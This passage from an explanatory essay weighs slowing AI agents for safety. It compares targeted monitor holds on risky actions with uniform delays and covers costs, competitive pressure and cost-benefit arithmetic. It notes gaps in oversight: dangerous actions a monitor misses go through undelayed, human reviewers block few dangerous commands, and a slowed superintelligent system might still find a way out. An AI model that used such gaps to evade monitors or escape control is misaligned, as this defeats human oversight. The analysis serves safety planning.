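new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p ÷ s

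Here p is the part's share of the original time, and s is how many times as fast the part becomes. Er reports that in Cerebras's test on office tasks, tokens arrived up to 14 times as fast and the tasks finished 5.6 times as fast. Solving for p gives about 0.88, so the model had spent about 88 percent of the original time writing tokens. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because 14 was the maximum speedup. If tokens arrived only ten times as fast on average, the share would be 91 percent.

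For a tenfold slowdown, s is 0.1. The 12 percent of the time spent on other things stays the same, and the 88 percent becomes 880 percent, so a job that took one hour now takes almost nine.

Other kinds of work depend less on token speed. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, measured how agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, spent their time. In coding, 39 percent went on running commands. In web search, 49 percent went on waiting for outside websites and services and about 10 percent on local programs. When agents answered questions from a stored collection of documents, searching the collection took 62 percent. If the rest was all time spent on the model, a tenfold slowdown would have these effects:

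| Type of work | Share of time spent on the model | Time for a one-hour job after a tenfold slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office tasks, Cerebras | 88% | 9.0 hours |
| Coding, Choi and colleagues | 61% | 6.5 hours |
| Web search, Choi and colleagues | about 40% | 4.6 hours |
| Questions about stored documents, Choi and colleagues | 38% | 4.4 hours |

The split of running time between the model and other software varies even within coding. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that the model took only 40 to 45 percent of the time, because starting up the agent and its software took almost as long. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), running tools took between 13 and 48 percent of the time, depending on the task and the software around the model. Operators who want to know how much throttling will slow their own agents should measure the model's share of those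 agents' running time.

A moderate slowdown lengthens tasks proportionally less for an agent that is already very fast. On the Ultrafast service, generating tokens takes only about 35 percent of the time in Cerebras's office tasks, because the other steps haven't sped up. Halving the token speed would make a task about 35 percent longer on Ultrafast, compared with 88 percent on the Standard service. Companies that buy the fastest service could give up some of that speed without losing much.

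Many agents could tolerate even a large slowdown. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 66 percent of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and that 15 of the 20 systems studied in depth could work in the background. Some ran in hourly or overnight batches. But developers said that even agents that take minutes were about ten times as fast as the people who previously did the work. A tenfold slowdown would remove nearly all of that advantage, and a company might then question whether it needs an agent.

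Slowing an agent also does more harm when a person is waiting for it. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday use of coding agents and found that a request took 4.3 minutes on average. With the coding share above, a tenfold slowdown would increase that to 28 minutes. The developer would have to start something else, and a colleague might change the same files before the agent finished.

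### Delaying a few actions or all of them

An operator can get more safety for the same lost time by delaying only the riskiest actions. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions on a task, and a monitor flags eight of them (2 percent), such as deleting records or sending payments. Holding each flagged action for five minutes adds 40 minutes to the task, while delaying all 400 actions by ten seconds each adds about 67 minutes.

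The targeted delay is also more useful. In five minutes, a reviewer has time to read a request, look up the account it affects and cancel the request. In ten seconds, they can read only about 40 words, and they would have to do that 400 times in a row.

A session of 400 actions is long but not extraordinary. In the records Zhu and colleagues collected, the average session contained 101 actions, and 1 percent of sessions had more than about 1,400. The targeted delay would add about 10 minutes to an average session, and the uniform delay would add about 17.

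A five-minute hold is 30 times as long as a ten-second delay, so holding selected actions saves time over delaying every action only if the monitor holds fewer than one in 30, or 3.3 percent. If it also held 5 percent of the harmless actions, roughly the rate at which Safety Sentry asked needless questions, the agent would wait another 98 minutes. At 0.4 percent, the false-block rate of Anthropic's two-stage monitor, the agent would wait about 8 more minutes.

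If an operator delays only the actions that a monitor flags, a dangerous action that the monitor misses goes through without the wait that a uniform delay would impose. The operator could reduce this risk by also delaying all actions of certain kinds, such as deletions on a live system, whether or not the monitor flags them.

Long holds also make an agent more expensive to run. Providers cache an agent's earlier text for a limited period, and reading it from the cache costs about a tenth as much as processing it again. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache failures occurred while the agent was waiting for a person. The median step in their records drew on about 119,000 tokens of earlier text. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard price, processing that text again costs about 95 cents instead of 10, so eight holds that outlast the cache would add about $7, which is a small expense for protecting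 a payment system but a noticeable one for routine work.

### The pressure to run fast

AI companies sell speed as a way to beat competitors. OpenAI introduced Ultrafast as "turning speed into a competitive advantage" and suggested that online shops use it to answer customers before they abandon a purchase. OpenAI's own researchers often run experiments overnight and read the results the next morning, and the company expects them to fit several rounds into a working day with Ultrafast. A laboratory that slows its agents would therefore fall behind both in serving customers and in developing the next model.

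The prices customers pay for extra speed give a rough idea of what a slowdown costs. Fast modes typically cost twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the token speed. The average coding request in Zhu and colleagues' records cost about $1 and took 4.3 minutes. A fast mode would add about $1 and save at most 1.6 minutes, because commands would take as long to run as before. The customer would therefore pay almost $40 per hour saved. That is a good deal for a company if a well-paid programmer is waiting for the result, but not if the job runs overnight.

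In cyber-defence, an AI system has to keep up with attackers, who have no reason to slow down themselves. The intruder described in the first section moved from one machine to others in 27 seconds. In that time, the agent from the earlier examples could take about 17 actions on the Ultrafast service and three on the Standard one. If its owner slowed it to a tenth of Standard speed, its first action would take 75 seconds.

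Armed forces face the same problem when they expect a fast attack. A crew defending against dozens of missiles can't spend two minutes on each, but the Patriot crew in Iraq would have done better to wait. A commander who requires crews to respond fast enough for the worst attack imaginable accepts more mistakes the rest of the time.

In some contests of the shooting game, Wang and colleagues delayed only the Qwen agents, which played against simple rule-based bots that reacted almost instantly. A three-second delay cut the Qwen agents' score in the last-survivor contest from 0.38 to 0.16. They stopped eliminating opponents, although the bots' skill had not changed.

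Two companies can end up running faster than either would like. Suppose two online shops compete for $100 of profit a day, and running agents fast costs a shop $20 a day in mistakes. If both run at the same speed, they share the $100 equally. If only one runs fast, it gets $80 and the other $20. After subtracting the cost of mistakes, one shop earns:

| | The other shop runs slowly | The other shop runs fast |
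| --- | --- | --- |
| This shop runs slowly | $50 | $20 |
| This shop runs fast | $60 | $30 |

Each shop earns $10 more by running fast, whatever its competitor does. So both run fast and earn $30 each, although each would earn $50 if both ran slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that slowed both shops would leave both better off, unless a third shop abroad ignored it.

If mistakes cost a shop more than $30 a day, it does better to run slowly even if its competitor doesn't. But when an agent leaks customers' data, the customers suffer much of the harm, and the shop may not count it. Laws that make companies pay for the harm their agents do to others would therefore give each company a reason to slow down even if its competitors don't.

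### Is the cost worth paying?

Slowing an AI system is easiest to justify when the delay is short and the possible loss is large. Suppose an hour of waiting costs a company $50. Holding eight of an agent's 400 actions for five minutes each then costs about $33. If a reviewer stops every dangerous one of those eight, the holds break even if they prevent one $100,000 loss in every 3,000 such sessions. A company that keeps its only customer records in one database might well accept that cost.

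But in Anthropic's test, people refused only about 14 percent of the dangerous commands. At that rate, the holds would break even only if such a loss threatened about one session in 420. A reviewer who used the full five minutes would probably catch more of the dangerous commands.

Opponents of slowing can also point out that delay itself does harm. An agent that diagnoses a hospital's computer failure in nine hours instead of one leaves staff without their records for eight more hours. A careful company that slows its agents may also lose customers to careless companies, which would then run more of the world's agents.

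Sometimes operators slow a system in order to reduce its capability. If an operator fears that a model might attack a defended network, slowing the model helps if it then can't react to the defenders in time. The slowed model could still write malicious software, because that task doesn't require fast reactions. The StarCraft researcher proposed slowing only to give weaker overseers more time, and expected that a far more intelligent system on slow hardware would eventually find a way out.

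When work can wait, holding a few irreversible actions seems well worth the delay, but slowing everything tenfold usually doesn't. In live tasks there is no time to hold most actions, so it makes more sense to let the system run at full speed but take only reversible actions.
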